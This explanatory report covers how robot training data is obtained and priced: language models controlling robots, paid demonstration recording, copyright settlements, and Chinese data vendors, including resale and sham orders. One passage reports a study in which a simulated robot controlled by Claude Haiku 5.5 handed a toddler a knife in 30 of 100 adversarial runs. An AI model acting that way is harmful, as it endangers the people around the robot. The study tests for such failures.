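Third, robots may be able to use skills that models learned mostly from text, images and code. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but other software had to move the robot. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify the gripper's positions itself. It briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of $\pi_{0.5}$ and other specialized models.

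In January 2026, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* found that general-purpose agents were good enough for simulated tasks that mainly require planning. The Decoder reported that in the CaP-X test, none of twelve leading models could write robot programs as reliable as human-written ones in a single attempt. In July, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and that they could not control a humanoid without a pretrained low-level policy.

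The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which put several models in control of a simulated G1. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

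Success varied widely by task. Astra got full marks for playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model also reached its goal in every navigation attempt. If all the navigation attempts counted as successes, these four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. No model put any laundry in the washing machine, and only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts across all the models. The robot did best where it could work out the answer and then make a few precise movements, and worst with cloth and awkward grasps.

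Astra's robot data for each task was therefore its own five practice attempts, with no demonstrations, though its original training data may have included robot recordings. Some controller faster than the language model presumably kept the G1 balanced, since a walking policy typically corrects the joints 50 times a second and the first Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to think.

Specialized policies are still better at complicated handling. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* covers a simulated contest among four general models. The models beat specialized policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a policy called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognized a pot but gripped it badly until the researchers told it to hold the handles. In a test of instruction following, the complete system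 averaged 32.5 minutes and 16.7 decisions, or nearly two minutes per decision.

General models also misread what the robot's cameras show. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models that behaved well in written scenarios often misunderstood the same situations when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so this rate is weak evidence of how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

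There is less evidence from physical robots. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells training data. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a task that involved selecting the right object, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. Each attempt cost about $5. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simpler task, so its advantage seems to come from adjusting its movements to what it sees.

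A few demonstrations can make such a model more reliable without training. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra study several demonstrations of a task and write down what each stage was supposed to achieve. If the task is to put a container on a tray, the goal of one stage might be "the gripper holds the container". In a new scene, the model plans a new grasp and path, leaves the fast movements to ordinary robot software, and checks the result before going on. The system succeeded 99.9% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks and 92.4% of the time on a version with altered conditions. The model completed some tasks without demonstrations, but not reliably enough for the researchers to keep those skills.

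### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind's humanoid results come from a specialized robot model, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents as the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that its success rate was 93% at closing a toolbox lid, up from 0% for the previous model, 75% at taking down a hanging mug, up from 29%, and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, up from 0%.

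The factory trial took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that an Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into matching containers, with 96% success. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast it worked.

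It is also unclear whether 96% refers to single brackets or complete sets. If it refers to single brackets, the robot would get all ten in a set right only 66% of the time. At Ambi's pace, a 4% failure rate would mean about 21 mistakes an hour.

The trial still used robot data. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apollo's maker Apptronik, said that a few weeks of post-training had greatly improved the model, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. DeepMind hasn't said how many hours of recordings that took or how much of that was demonstrations. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that the previous version could adapt to a new robot in a few hours, which suggests that much of the work is in learning the task rather than adapting to the robot's body.

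### What people still have to show

Walking is the clearest case in which simulation has replaced demonstrations. Most methods for training robots to handle objects still use demonstrations, but they use fewer or use them at an earlier stage of training.

| Route | Human demonstrations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Walking in simulation | None needed, though motion capture helps with natural movement | Replaces them |
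| Handling objects in simulation | None for some simple tasks, a few real ones when the simulator multiplies them | Replaces some, reduces others |
| $\pi^*_{0.6}$ | Tens of thousands of hours, then some for each task | Reduces the number needed for reliability |
| Engineered robots at work | Few or none in principle, but engineers have to build a system for the task | Replaces them for narrow jobs |
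| GPT-6.2 Astra | None for the tested tasks | Replaces them for some slow, simulated tasks |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Amount undisclosed, with a few weeks of post-training for the factory | No clear evidence of replacement |

Language models could further reduce the number of human demonstrations needed by acting as the demonstrators. A model that takes half an hour over a task is too slow to use in a kitchen, but a developer can record its successful attempts, speed them up and train a small, fast policy on them. Nie and colleagues suggest using their system's verified runs this way, and the January work on agents proposes the same for simulated runs. The method can only supply demonstrations of tasks the language model can already do, and the evidence from the simulated G1 suggests it can't yet do laundry.

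## How text was acquired and how demonstrations are acquired

Language-model developers copied text that already existed, and most of the arguments about permission and payment came afterwards. For robot demonstrations, somebody still has to arrange for people to record themselves doing tasks such as laundry.

### Copy first, pay later

A crawler is a program that downloads a web page and then the pages it links to. If an average page takes up 100 kilobytes, and moving and storing a gigabyte costs ten cents, one cent pays for a thousand pages. Many developers skip crawling because a nonprofit called Common Crawl gives away copies of a large part of the web. Its pages made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. Developers of image generators got their pictures in the same way, often with labels. LAION-5B, a collection from 2022, links to 5.85 billion web images and pairs each with its description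 from the page.

Few of the people who made this material had agreed to its use in training, and some of them sued. The largest known copyright payout came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in 2024. AP (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. In 2025 William Alsup, then the judge, found that training chatbots on copyrighted books wasn't illegal but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. So the payment is mainly for piracy, not for training. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, and it says it didn't use any part of the two pirate libraries to train its commercially released models. Authors can still sue over what Claude writes.

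The court gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, but authors will probably wait until late 2027 for the full amount because Anthropic is paying in instalments. According to the Authors Guild, the first three, totalling $1.05 billion, were due by 25 September 2026, and the last $450 million is due a year later. The administrators said on the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, that they expected to send authors about 70% of each award in the week of 23 November.

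In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, Georgia Tech professor Deven Desai said that books cost about $20 on average and that Anthropic "should've just bought them." At that price, the 482,000 books covered by the settlement would have cost about $9.6 million, less than 1% of the settlement amount.

As of early November 2026, a New York judge had yet to decide the bigger question of whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes the case, which the newspaper filed in December 2023. The Times and other publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. If they won on every work and the court awarded $750 each, the usual legal minimum, OpenAI would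 owe $8.1 billion. The US government has backed OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes neither side. It argues that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

Some owners sell licences instead. Bloomberg Government mentions "multimillion-dollar" deals between OpenAI and major publishers, signed partly to avoid lawsuits, but gives no exact sums. Reddit said in its February 2024 prospectus that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, so the longest should end in early 2027. Reddit has also sued Anthropic for using its posts without permission.

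Developers could hardly have paid such rates for all their text at the start. If a book has 100,000 words, the 12.5 trillion words behind Goldberg's estimate would fill 125 million books. Those would cost $375 billion at $3,000 each, or $2.5 billion at Desai's $20. The largest companies can afford the lower sum now, but a research laboratory couldn't in 2020.

Language-model developers later began to commission new text, first contractors' answers like those used to train InstructGPT and then work by specialists. Some of the companies that supplied this work now sell robot data. For example, according to Sacra's *Micro1 ships Ray-Ban kits for robotics*, micro1 used to have people judge chatbots' answers and now also sends them camera glasses to record everyday tasks.

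### Recordings made to order

In autumn 2025 an unnamed robotics startup in New York advertised on Craigslist for first-person iPhone video of people cooking and doing laundry at home. Davis (2025), in *AI Companies Will Pay to Watch You Cook and Clean. Here's Why*, reports that the startup wanted two to four hours a day of tasks it would specify.

Larger buyers specify their orders in more detail. For Kareer and colleagues' spice rack, such a buyer might order 50 attempts in each of 32 kitchens, with cameras on the head and both wrists, the hands always in view, and a text label for every subtask. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that customers of the startup Memories.ai increasingly want a wider range of workplaces, tasks and camera angles. Some ask for wrist cameras because a head camera can miss the exact moment a hand touches an object.

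Buying existing video falls between scraping and commissioning new recordings. Davis mentions online creators who were selling unused footage to AI companies in early 2025. The footage already existed, so the companies paid only for access, but they could not choose where the camera pointed.

Many developers can copy an existing web page without anyone writing it again, and the millionth page costs no more to copy than the first. Each new hour of commissioned demonstrations, however, takes at least an hour of somebody's time, and often more because buyers reject some of the recordings. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* quotes Ravi Rajalingam, founder of the data company Objectways, as saying that only about half the video his contractors submit is usable. At that rate, a buyer who needs 1,000 usable hours has to have people record about 2,000.

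Filming demonstrations in homes also requires the residents' permission, whereas a crawler can reach any public page. Rajalingam says 90% of his customers are in the US, and some pay extra for recordings from American homes because they expect to sell their first robots there. He points out that Indian kitchens and brooms are quite different. Workplaces are harder to access than homes because both the employer and the worker have to agree. Sureform, a startup, arranges this access by connecting hotels, warehouses and restaurants with robotics laboratories.

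Buyers may also find old recordings hard to reuse. If a developer redesigns its robot's hand, the action labels in its teleoperated recordings no longer match the hand. Human video stays useful longer because the developer can retarget it to the new hand, but it can have the wrong camera angle or leave out the wrists. Puneet Jindal, co-founder of the data company Labellerr AI, told Yang that even robotics laboratories "don't know what data will be needed 12 months from now."

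A company that buys demonstration video can ask for consent before recording starts. In *Bartz*, the administrators had to compile contact details from more than 170 publishers and several writers' groups, then write to nearly 595,000 people who might own rights to the books. A company that orders video can usually reach the person wearing the camera, because somebody has to pay them. But that person's consent doesn't cover a flatmate who walks through the kitchen.

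### Outside vendors

Scale AI built its business on preparing data for language and vision models. Davison reports in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the company collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in less than a year, using human operators and robots that collect data by themselves. Scale adds notes on each task's goal, its steps and any point where the attempt failed. Ben Levin, who runs this part of the business, argues that no robotics company can produce enough data alone, so buying from a large supplier saves time and money. He is selling the data, but his argument is reasonable for a small developer that can't recruit people in dozens of countries.

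micro1 does recruit them. Yang reports that about 4,000 people in 71 countries send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. That is about 40 hours each, close to the ten hours a week that micro1 asks for. They alternate between chores such as cooking, gardening and pet care, and the company encourages them to record anything they would like a robot to do.

Two former Meta researchers founded Memories.ai, which makes its own camera. The camera weighs under 45 grams and attaches magnetically to a mount on the head, chest or wrist. The company also labels the video by moment, so customers can search for "opening a jar". According to Shao, three of the top five AI laboratories are customers, but the company won't name them.

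Memories.ai says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing. If each person recorded 40 hours, as at micro1, that would take 25,000 people. At $5 an hour, near the bottom of the range Yang gives, the recordings would cost $5 million, almost a third of all the venture capital the company has raised. So either customers had already paid for much of the work, the pay was very low, or many of those hours haven't passed a quality check.

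Vendors often subcontract to smaller companies. 易 describes Chinese orders that go through several layers of subcontractors before they reach the person wearing the camera. Some subcontractors find factories willing to take part, and others hand out devices or recruit workers.

### Robot makers that recruit people themselves

Tesla hired its own demonstrators early on. In August 2024, *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits* (Rogelberg, 2024) described job listings for people to demonstrate movements for the company's Optimus humanoid. Applicants had to be between 5 foot 7 and 5 foot 11 to operate the suits, and able to walk for more than seven hours a day. These requirements make sense for data meant for one robot, but they rule out most of the public. Animesh Garg, a robotics professor and Nvidia researcher, said Tesla would easily need half a billion dollars'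 worth of data collection, with no guarantee of success.

Figure first tried to buy data from vendors. It writes in *Introducing Index* that no vendor could provide the volume, variety or quality it needed, so it built its own app and kept the recordings for itself. By the public launch in August 2026, Figure had paid contributors $15 million, or roughly 94 cents per video. It promised to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the following year, without saying how much would go to each. Downloads rose from 264,000 in August to 1.26 million by October, according to 易.

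Index works a little differently from an ordinary order. Contributors pick tasks and record them wherever they live or work, and Figure does much of its selecting afterwards:

1. Software rejects video with technical faults or the wrong content.
2. Staff check samples from each contributor for attempts to cheat the software.
3. The system discards clips that look too much like ones Figure has already accepted.
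4. Task quotas and groupings of similar clips keep any one kind of video from taking over the dataset.
5. A model writes captions for what remains.

The third step is a sensible response to the scaling results, in which extra demonstrations from the same place soon stopped helping. Figure reports 373 different tasks and 116 environments for every 1,000 hours, an average of under nine hours per environment. It also gets access to homes by letting customers book a contributor through the app to do their chores, which gives Figure new kitchens to record in.

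### Companies with large workforces

JD.com already runs most of the settings where it could record demonstrations, so it doesn't need to recruit them. Yicai Global's *China's JD.Com Puts Embodied AI at Core of Strategic Layout* (2026) lists more than 3,800 warehouses, over 10,000 shops and other outlets, and a cleaning service whose 50,000 employees work in nearly 10 million households a year. In *JD.com wants to build the infrastructure robots still lack*, Cheng suggests that recordings of those cleaners could become training examples.

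In March 2026, JD.com aimed to collect 5 million hours of human video in the first year and more than 10 million by the end of the second, plus a million hours of data from robots. The plan's 600,000 participants would include over 100,000 JD.com employees and up to 500,000 outsiders, according to Gasgoo's *JD.com to Build World's Largest Embodied Intelligence Data Collection Center* (2026).

The deadline for the 10 million hours is unclear. *JD.com Unveils Robotics Strategy at World Robot Conference* (2026), the company's own announcement from August, promised them "over the next two years", and in November an executive again said within two years. If each statement started a new two-year period, the deadline has moved from March to November 2028. 中金在线's *京东公布建设全球最大具身数采中心进展* (2026) reports that by November JD.com had recorded over 100,000 tasks in more than 100 kinds of setting, but doesn't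 give the hours. If each task were a single one-hour recording, that would be 2% of the first-year target. But "tasks" could also mean kinds of task, each recorded many times, and the total could then be much higher.

### State-backed centres and open datasets

China's state-backed training centres pay for space and equipment that a small robot maker would struggle to afford. The Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) counts 16 settings at Shijingshan. The centre records 400 hours a day, an average of 25 hours per setting, so it has to keep rearranging the settings to get much variety. It uses Leju's Kuavo robots, so another manufacturer would have to adapt the recordings to its own machine.

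State and company efforts overlap. JD.com, for example, runs a collection centre in Suqian that has been open, with provincial-level status, since October 2025, according to Xinhua's *Glimpse of e-commerce giant JD.com's robot data collection center* (2026).

Open datasets mostly began in universities. Hao-Shu Fang started RH20T in 2021 to cover tasks that depend on touch, such as cutting vegetables and plugging in USB cables. The dataset contains over 110,000 robot recordings with force, touch and sound, each paired with a video of a person. Karl Pertsch, an organizer of Open X-Embodiment, told Davison that the largest datasets in research use around 2023 held a few tens of hours. Open X-Embodiment reached about 2,000 hours within months because its contributors pooled recordings they already had. DROID required new recordings, so one of Pertsch's colleagues drove robots between locations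 in rented vans.

Companies now publish much larger collections. The free ones from NVIDIA and Lightwheel are each about 50 times the size of Open X-Embodiment, though they show people rather than robots. Both companies presumably have commercial reasons for releasing them. NVIDIA sells the chips that developers need for training, and a free dataset is good advertising for Lightwheel, which sells data.

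### Will private data give a lasting advantage?

Figure is betting heavily that exclusive data will give it a lead. Language-model developers could all crawl roughly the same web, so public text gave none of them much of an advantage, but nobody else can download Figure's Index. JD.com's technical committee chairman, Cao Peng, likewise calls the company's shops, warehouses and services a "unique data edge". A rival could buy the same cameras in a week, but getting 50,000 cleaners into people's homes would take much longer.

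A developer with its own collection system can also respond to its robots' failures. If a robot keeps dropping wet plates, the developer can request more demonstrations of handling wet plates that day. A competitor with a copy of last year's recordings would have no easy way to get new ones.

But a rival can probably use somebody else's video of mopping a floor instead of JD.com's. A manager at a Chinese data company told 易 that the business is easy to enter and offers little protection from competitors. At its current rate, micro1 would need about six months to collect a million hours, and Memories.ai says it did so in one month. Recordings are also easy to copy once they leave the company that made them, and a vendor may sell the same hour to several buyers unless the contract forbids it.

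Free collections reduce the advantage further. If Dyna's results apply elsewhere, a developer using only a free collection of 100,000 hours would be about eight percentage points behind one with a million hours, a small gain for 900,000 extra hours. But that figure is an average. Dyna's robots managed the lockbox task only after training on the full million hours, and a customer who wants a robot to use a key would pay for that ability.

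Fang calls open and private data "complementary". Open datasets give researchers common tests and methods, while companies add scale and the unusual cases their products need. JD.com seems to agree at least partly, since it has set up a marketplace for robot data and already supplies other robotics companies, including UBTech. Selling its recordings would be odd if it believed they were worth most when nobody else had them, although it may be keeping the best ones.

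Private video of ordinary housework will probably lose its advantage first. 易 expects downward pressure on prices for such footage, and expects footage of rare settings or precise touch data to earn more. Recordings from a company's own robots at work should also be hard to match, because a competitor would need a similar fleet making similar mistakes. Access to unusual workplaces could matter just as much. Sureform's example is repairing downed power lines. If a power company let only one developer film its repair crews, that developer would have footage its rivals could not order from the public, at least until another power company agreed to do the same.

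## What an hour of demonstrations costs and sells for

Prices for ordinary footage have fallen a lot. In October 2026 a Chinese vendor reported selling raw single-camera video for 15 to 20 yuan an hour (about $2 to $3 at 7 yuan to the dollar). Teleoperated data usually sold for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. Almost all published prices come from China, and some have only one person as their source, so it helps to first work out what an hour should cost.

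### An hour recorded on a robot

*AoE* (2026), a research project at the Chinese company Ant Group, compares the cost of equipping one person to record demonstrations. Teleoperation equipment costs more than $50,000, a headset or motion-capture gloves more than $2,000, a handheld gripper $300 to $800, and a mount for the person's own phone less than $20.

For teleoperation, the price of the robot matters less than how much usable data it records in a day. Leaving out premises and processing, an hour costs

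$$C = \frac{nW + R}{u}$$

where $n$ is the number of operators per robot, $W$ is a day's wages for one of them, $R$ is the value the robot loses each day, and $u$ is the number of usable hours it records.

*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), a newsletter analysis, collects cost figures for robots and their operators. Leju's Kuavo humanoid sells for an average of 308,100 yuan, according to the company's stock-exchange filing, which is 281 yuan a day when spread over three years. Operators earn 21 to 26 yuan an hour for shifts of 7.5 to 9.5 hours, or about 200 yuan a day. A robot with one operator therefore costs around 481 yuan a day, regardless of how much data it records.

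The newsletter has two very different figures for AgiBot's output. In June 2025 a reporter watched one station, set up as a drinks shop, record about 200 clips a day. Clips in AgiBot's public dataset average 10.7 seconds, so 200 clips amount to about 36 minutes of data. But the whole site had collected just over a million clips in about nine months, which works out to 6.6 minutes per robot per day across 100 robots. The last row below applies the same costs to the Shijingshan centre's stated output, with two trainers per robot.

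| Output | Usable data per robot per day | Wages and robot, per usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, one busy station | 36 minutes | about 800 yuan |
| AgiBot, average for the site | 6.6 minutes | about 4,400 yuan |
| Shijingshan, as stated | 4 hours | about 170 yuan |

The newsletter uses the AgiBot figures to argue that Chinese centres probably sell below cost. But the 4,400 yuan estimate is likely too high, because it is based on AgiBot paying an operator for every robot every day, including idle ones. If AgiBot paid operators only at working stations, the cost falls to about 2,900 yuan. The estimate may also be high because the site was new and "over a million" clips could mean many more. Shijingshan's four hours, on the other hand, is the operator's own figure and may describe a good day.

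A third estimate comes from Huang Siyun's *数采商眼里的具身智能* (2026), an investigation for the business magazine Caijing. Its main source, a data vendor, had dealt with centres that spent 500 to 1,000 yuan per hour of data. By the formula above, a robot with one operator would record between half an hour and an hour of usable data a day at that cost, or slightly more once premises and processing are included. That seems plausible for work with so many resets and failed attempts.

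### An hour recorded without a robot

Suppose a vendor pays a shopkeeper in a small Chinese town 35 yuan an hour to wear a camera. Caijing reports that such people accept no less than 30 to 35 yuan. Rental prices are a fair guide to the cost of the device. 易 reports that Maniformer, a data company that AgiBot set up, rents out a head-worn recorder for 19 to 39 yuan a day. At six hours of recording a day, the device adds about 5 yuan an hour, for a total of about 40 yuan per recorded hour.

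The vendor can't sell all the footage it records. Yuan Rizheng, who runs a Chinese data company called EgoScale (unrelated to the NVIDIA project of that name), says in Leiphone's *对话 EgoScale 创始人* (2026) that 80% of his footage is usable, whereas many competitors manage 50% or even 10%. JD.com claims 95%, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*. Both companies benefit from reporting a high figure, and neither explains how strictly the footage was checked.

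| Share of footage accepted | Recording cost per accepted hour |
|---|---|
| 95% | 42 yuan |
| 80% | 50 yuan |
| 50% | 80 yuan |
| 10% | 400 yuan |

These figures assume that the vendor pays for every recorded hour. Maniformer's platform pays only for hours it has approved, so the collector bears the loss from the first round of rejections. The customer then checks the approved hours too. If the platform approves 800 of 1,000 recorded hours and the customer accepts 80% of those, Maniformer has paid for 800 hours and can sell 640. 易 explains that customers return approved video when the movement data is incomplete or the task isn't what they ordered. By then the vendor has usually paid for processing too.

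Robot-free capture needs a steady supply of new places to film, though not a training centre. The vendor in the Caijing investigation sends recruiters from shop to shop to ask owners whether they would like to earn some money, and many owners assume it is a scam. After 100 to 150 hours in one shop, the footage becomes repetitive and the recruiters have to find another.

Uploading is cheap by comparison. At ten cents a gigabyte, moving and storing an hour of compressed video costs about 1.6 yuan, and extra cameras add to this. Yuan told Leiphone that his collectors wear a cap with two cameras and upload the day's work wirelessly, so they can get feedback and new tasks the next day. He says a six-camera device records too much to upload in a day. Companies that rely on memory cards need local staff to gather and copy them.

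### The cost of cleaning and labelling

Processing is the hardest cost to estimate. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*. By those figures, processing accounts for more than 80% of the total.

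A cost of 600 to 800 yuan an hour can't be typical of everything on sale, because robot-free data sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour and vendors would lose money on every sale. The expert may have meant footage made for one customer and labelled largely by hand. If an annotator costs 25 yuan an hour, about the same as a robot operator, then 500 to 700 yuan buys 20 to 28 hours of work on each hour of video. An annotator could spend that long marking every subtask and correcting finger positions, but would hardly need that long to check software-generated labels.

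Even highly automated companies still employ many people for this. Yuan's company has fewer than 20 full-time staff but uses 800 annotators, as well as about 1,500 collectors in a given month. Customers also want different formats, such as 1080p or 720p video, or a picture cropped to 4:3, and Yuan says he could list about 30 such details. Conversions introduce errors, which his team then has to find.

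Costs are probably falling. JD.com said in April 2026 that it had cut its overall processing costs by 60%, though it didn't give the starting figure. If ChinaTalk's expert could achieve the same saving, processing would cost 200 to 280 yuan, which is still too much for the cheaper kinds of robot-free data.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The table gives Chinese prices by date, drawn from Caijing, 易, and OODA Loop's *Hype or real cash flow*, which covers AgiBot's sales of data from its Shanghai site.

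| Date | Kind of data | Yuan per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Single-camera video | over 200 | Caijing |
| 2026, month not given | Single-camera video | over 100 | Caijing |
| About August 2026 | Single-camera video, asking price | 50 | Caijing |
| October 2026 | Single-camera video, asking price | 30 | Caijing |
| October 2026 | Raw single-camera video, actual sales | 15–20 | Caijing |
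| October 2026 | Video of unclear origin | 3–5 | Caijing |
| October 2026 | Recordings with gloves, two lenses and labels | 150–200 | Caijing |
| November 2026 | Robot-free data in general | 100–300 | 易 |
| June 2026 | AgiBot's data | up to several hundred | OODA Loop |
| October 2026 | Teleoperated data | 500–1,000 | Caijing |
| November 2026 | Teleoperated data | 500–1,000 | 易 |

The gap between 15–20 yuan and 100–300 yuan for robot-free data comes mostly from differences in the product. The lower price buys a video file, while the higher one can include depth from a second lens, finger positions from a glove, or labels. Buyers of raw video still have to pay for processing, whether they hire annotators or use their own software. Some of the remaining gap may come from comparing asking prices with sale prices, since vendors asking 30 yuan for raw video got about half to two thirds of that.

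The price of teleoperated data looks more stable, but the evidence for this is weak. The same round range appears in several places and may come from one source. Caijing's vendor says some centres spend 500 to 1,000 yuan to produce an hour of data and have offered it for a few hundred yuan without finding a buyer. So the usual quoted price is probably higher than many centres can get.

Most documented US figures are wages. Live in the Future cites job advertisements offering robot operators $25 to $35 an hour. At $30, labour would cost about $130 per hour of data at Shijingshan's stated output, and about $430 at the output of AgiBot's busy station. That is roughly 900 to 3,000 yuan, excluding the cost of the robot, so an hour of teleoperation data is likely to cost more to produce in the United States than it sells for in China. Figure's 94 cents per video is a payment for data rather than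 a wage, but the clips vary in length, so it doesn't convert into an hourly price.

### A vendor called Lao Tai

The Caijing investigation explains how raw video can sell for less than the shopkeeper's pay. Most of it rests on the account of one vendor, identified by the pseudonym Lao Tai. He complains about practices that undercut him and admits taking part in others.

Lao Tai has been in the business for a year or two, and his company has grown from a few people to several dozen. It manages more than a thousand collectors in small cities and county towns through cleaning firms, labour agencies and crowdsourcing. He expects turnover of nearly 100 million yuan this year if orders go well. He can't be earning most of that from raw video at current prices. A thousand people recording eight hours a day for 300 days would produce 2.4 million hours, worth at most 48 million yuan at 20 yuan an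 hour. Presumably much of his turnover comes from labelled or two-lens recordings, or from sales earlier in the year.

A robot maker or model developer orders data from a company like his. He gives the recording devices to agencies, which subcontract the work. In a short chain, a task that starts at 50 yuan an hour goes through two or three subcontractors, who each keep 5 or 10 yuan, and the collector gets 20 or 30. In the longest chain he describes, data that sells for 120 yuan goes through five or six middlemen, and the person recording it in a village gets 5 yuan.

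Subcontracting can therefore make recording much cheaper, mainly by finding people who will accept less pay. Lao Tai says that using workers in Southeast Asia saves little, because agency fees bring the cost back to about the Chinese level. Another way to cut costs is to record people while they do their normal jobs. 易 describes a clothing factory that gives its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan for each hour they wear a camera. The factory already pays their normal wages, so the vendor only has to cover the supplement, the device and the middlemen.

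Neither method explains how data can sell for 3 to 5 yuan an hour, which wouldn't cover most collectors' pay. Lao Tai says such data, known in the trade as "black data", usually comes from long subcontracting chains or from people who resell copies they kept.

### Selling the same hour five times

Anyone who handles a memory card before delivery can copy it. To prevent this, Lao Tai developed his own headband, which encrypts the video and uploads it without keeping a copy. Some collection teams then put a GoPro next to the customer's device and kept the GoPro's footage. Others had people wear equipment from several companies at once, but gave up because the headband was heavy and the cameras filmed one another. A simpler method was to hold two phones together with a rubber band, so that the second phone recorded footage for the next customer.

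Lao Tai's contracts generally forbid customers from reselling his data, but he has no good way to enforce this. "You sell it once, he can sell it five times," he told Caijing. One robot maker told him openly that it was preparing to go public and would resell whatever it bought to bring in income. Other sellers pass off blurry video from free foreign datasets as their own.

EconoTimes reports that buyers often dictate the lighting, background and movements, and that their contracts may then forbid the vendor to sell the recording to anyone else. These terms protect the buyer's advantage, but they make honest vendors more expensive than dishonest ones. If an accepted hour costs 50 yuan to record, a vendor who keeps to an exclusive contract needs the whole 50 yuan from one customer. A seller who finds five buyers covers the cost at 10 yuan each, and one who has copied someone else's recording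 makes a profit at almost any price.

Buyers now use software to compare a new batch with data they already own. This can stop a company from buying the same hour twice, but it can't reveal that a competitor has bought it too. Software that looks only for identical files would miss a duplicate filmed on a second phone, because that phone records from a slightly different position. Most buyers also get a sample or the entire batch from the vendor and spot-check it before deciding whether to pay.

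Two vendors may have nearly the same data even if neither copied the other. Yuan told Leiphone that labour agencies work for several data companies, and when they finish one order they offer the same people and places to the next company. A large customer who had looked at samples from 40 or 50 suppliers told him that several looked identical. Yuan was explaining why customers should choose his company, but his account is plausible because agencies have a reason to find new work for idle workers. An exclusive licence covers only the recordings, so the same workers can later repeat the same tasks in the same places for another company.

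### Centres with robots and no buyers

Robot makers often set up training centres as joint ventures with local governments. The joint venture buys the maker's robots, and the maker promises to buy a certain amount of data over the next few years. The maker therefore gets its sales now, while the centre has to wait for its income. Lao Tai says makers can postpone their purchases or demand a lower price once the market has fallen. The centre can't easily sell to anyone else, because other makers' robots use different data formats.

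*China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026) summarizes a separate investigation by the Chinese outlet LatePost that found similar problems. Visitors to some centres found robots idle for long periods and data unsold. One centre had spent 80 million yuan on robots and resold some to schools when it realized how long it would take to recover the money.

Poor data quality may be another reason for weak sales. Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robotics company Unbounded Dynamics, says in Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* that the centres lack the complexity of real factories and shops. Several robot makers have started collecting their own data, which leaves fewer customers for data from other sources.

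Robot makers face less risk than the data-collection centres. Leju sold 577 Kuavo robots in 2025, and about 45% of the revenue, or some 80 million yuan, came from buyers who wanted them for data collection. Leju earns that money whether or not anyone buys the recordings. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* argues that most of the risk falls on the centres, and so largely on public funds.

### Orders made for show

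More than 20 Chinese robotics companies planned to list their shares in Hong Kong in 2026, and several asked Lao Tai to trade with them so that both sides could show more orders. He agreed at least once, despite the tax and financial risks, and said it was a way of making a friend. Under that contract, worth several million yuan, one side bought components and the other bought data. They exchanged payments, but neither side delivered anything.

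Suppose a robot maker "buys" 5 million yuan of data from a vendor, which "buys" 5 million yuan of components in return. The payments cancel out, and each company reports 5 million yuan of revenue. They could have written 10 million into both contracts at little extra cost, apart from tax, so the prices in such contracts are no guide to what the data is worth. Any estimate of the market that adds up contracts will be too high. Lao Tai says that in more elaborate versions, the money passes through three or four companies before returning to the first.

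Someone later asked him to accept a payment from a company and hand part of it to a named person in cash. He didn't agree but said he would think about it. He also repeated hearsay from a colleague about a buyer who pays 1 million yuan for equipment worth about 600,000 and a seller who quietly returns the other 400,000.

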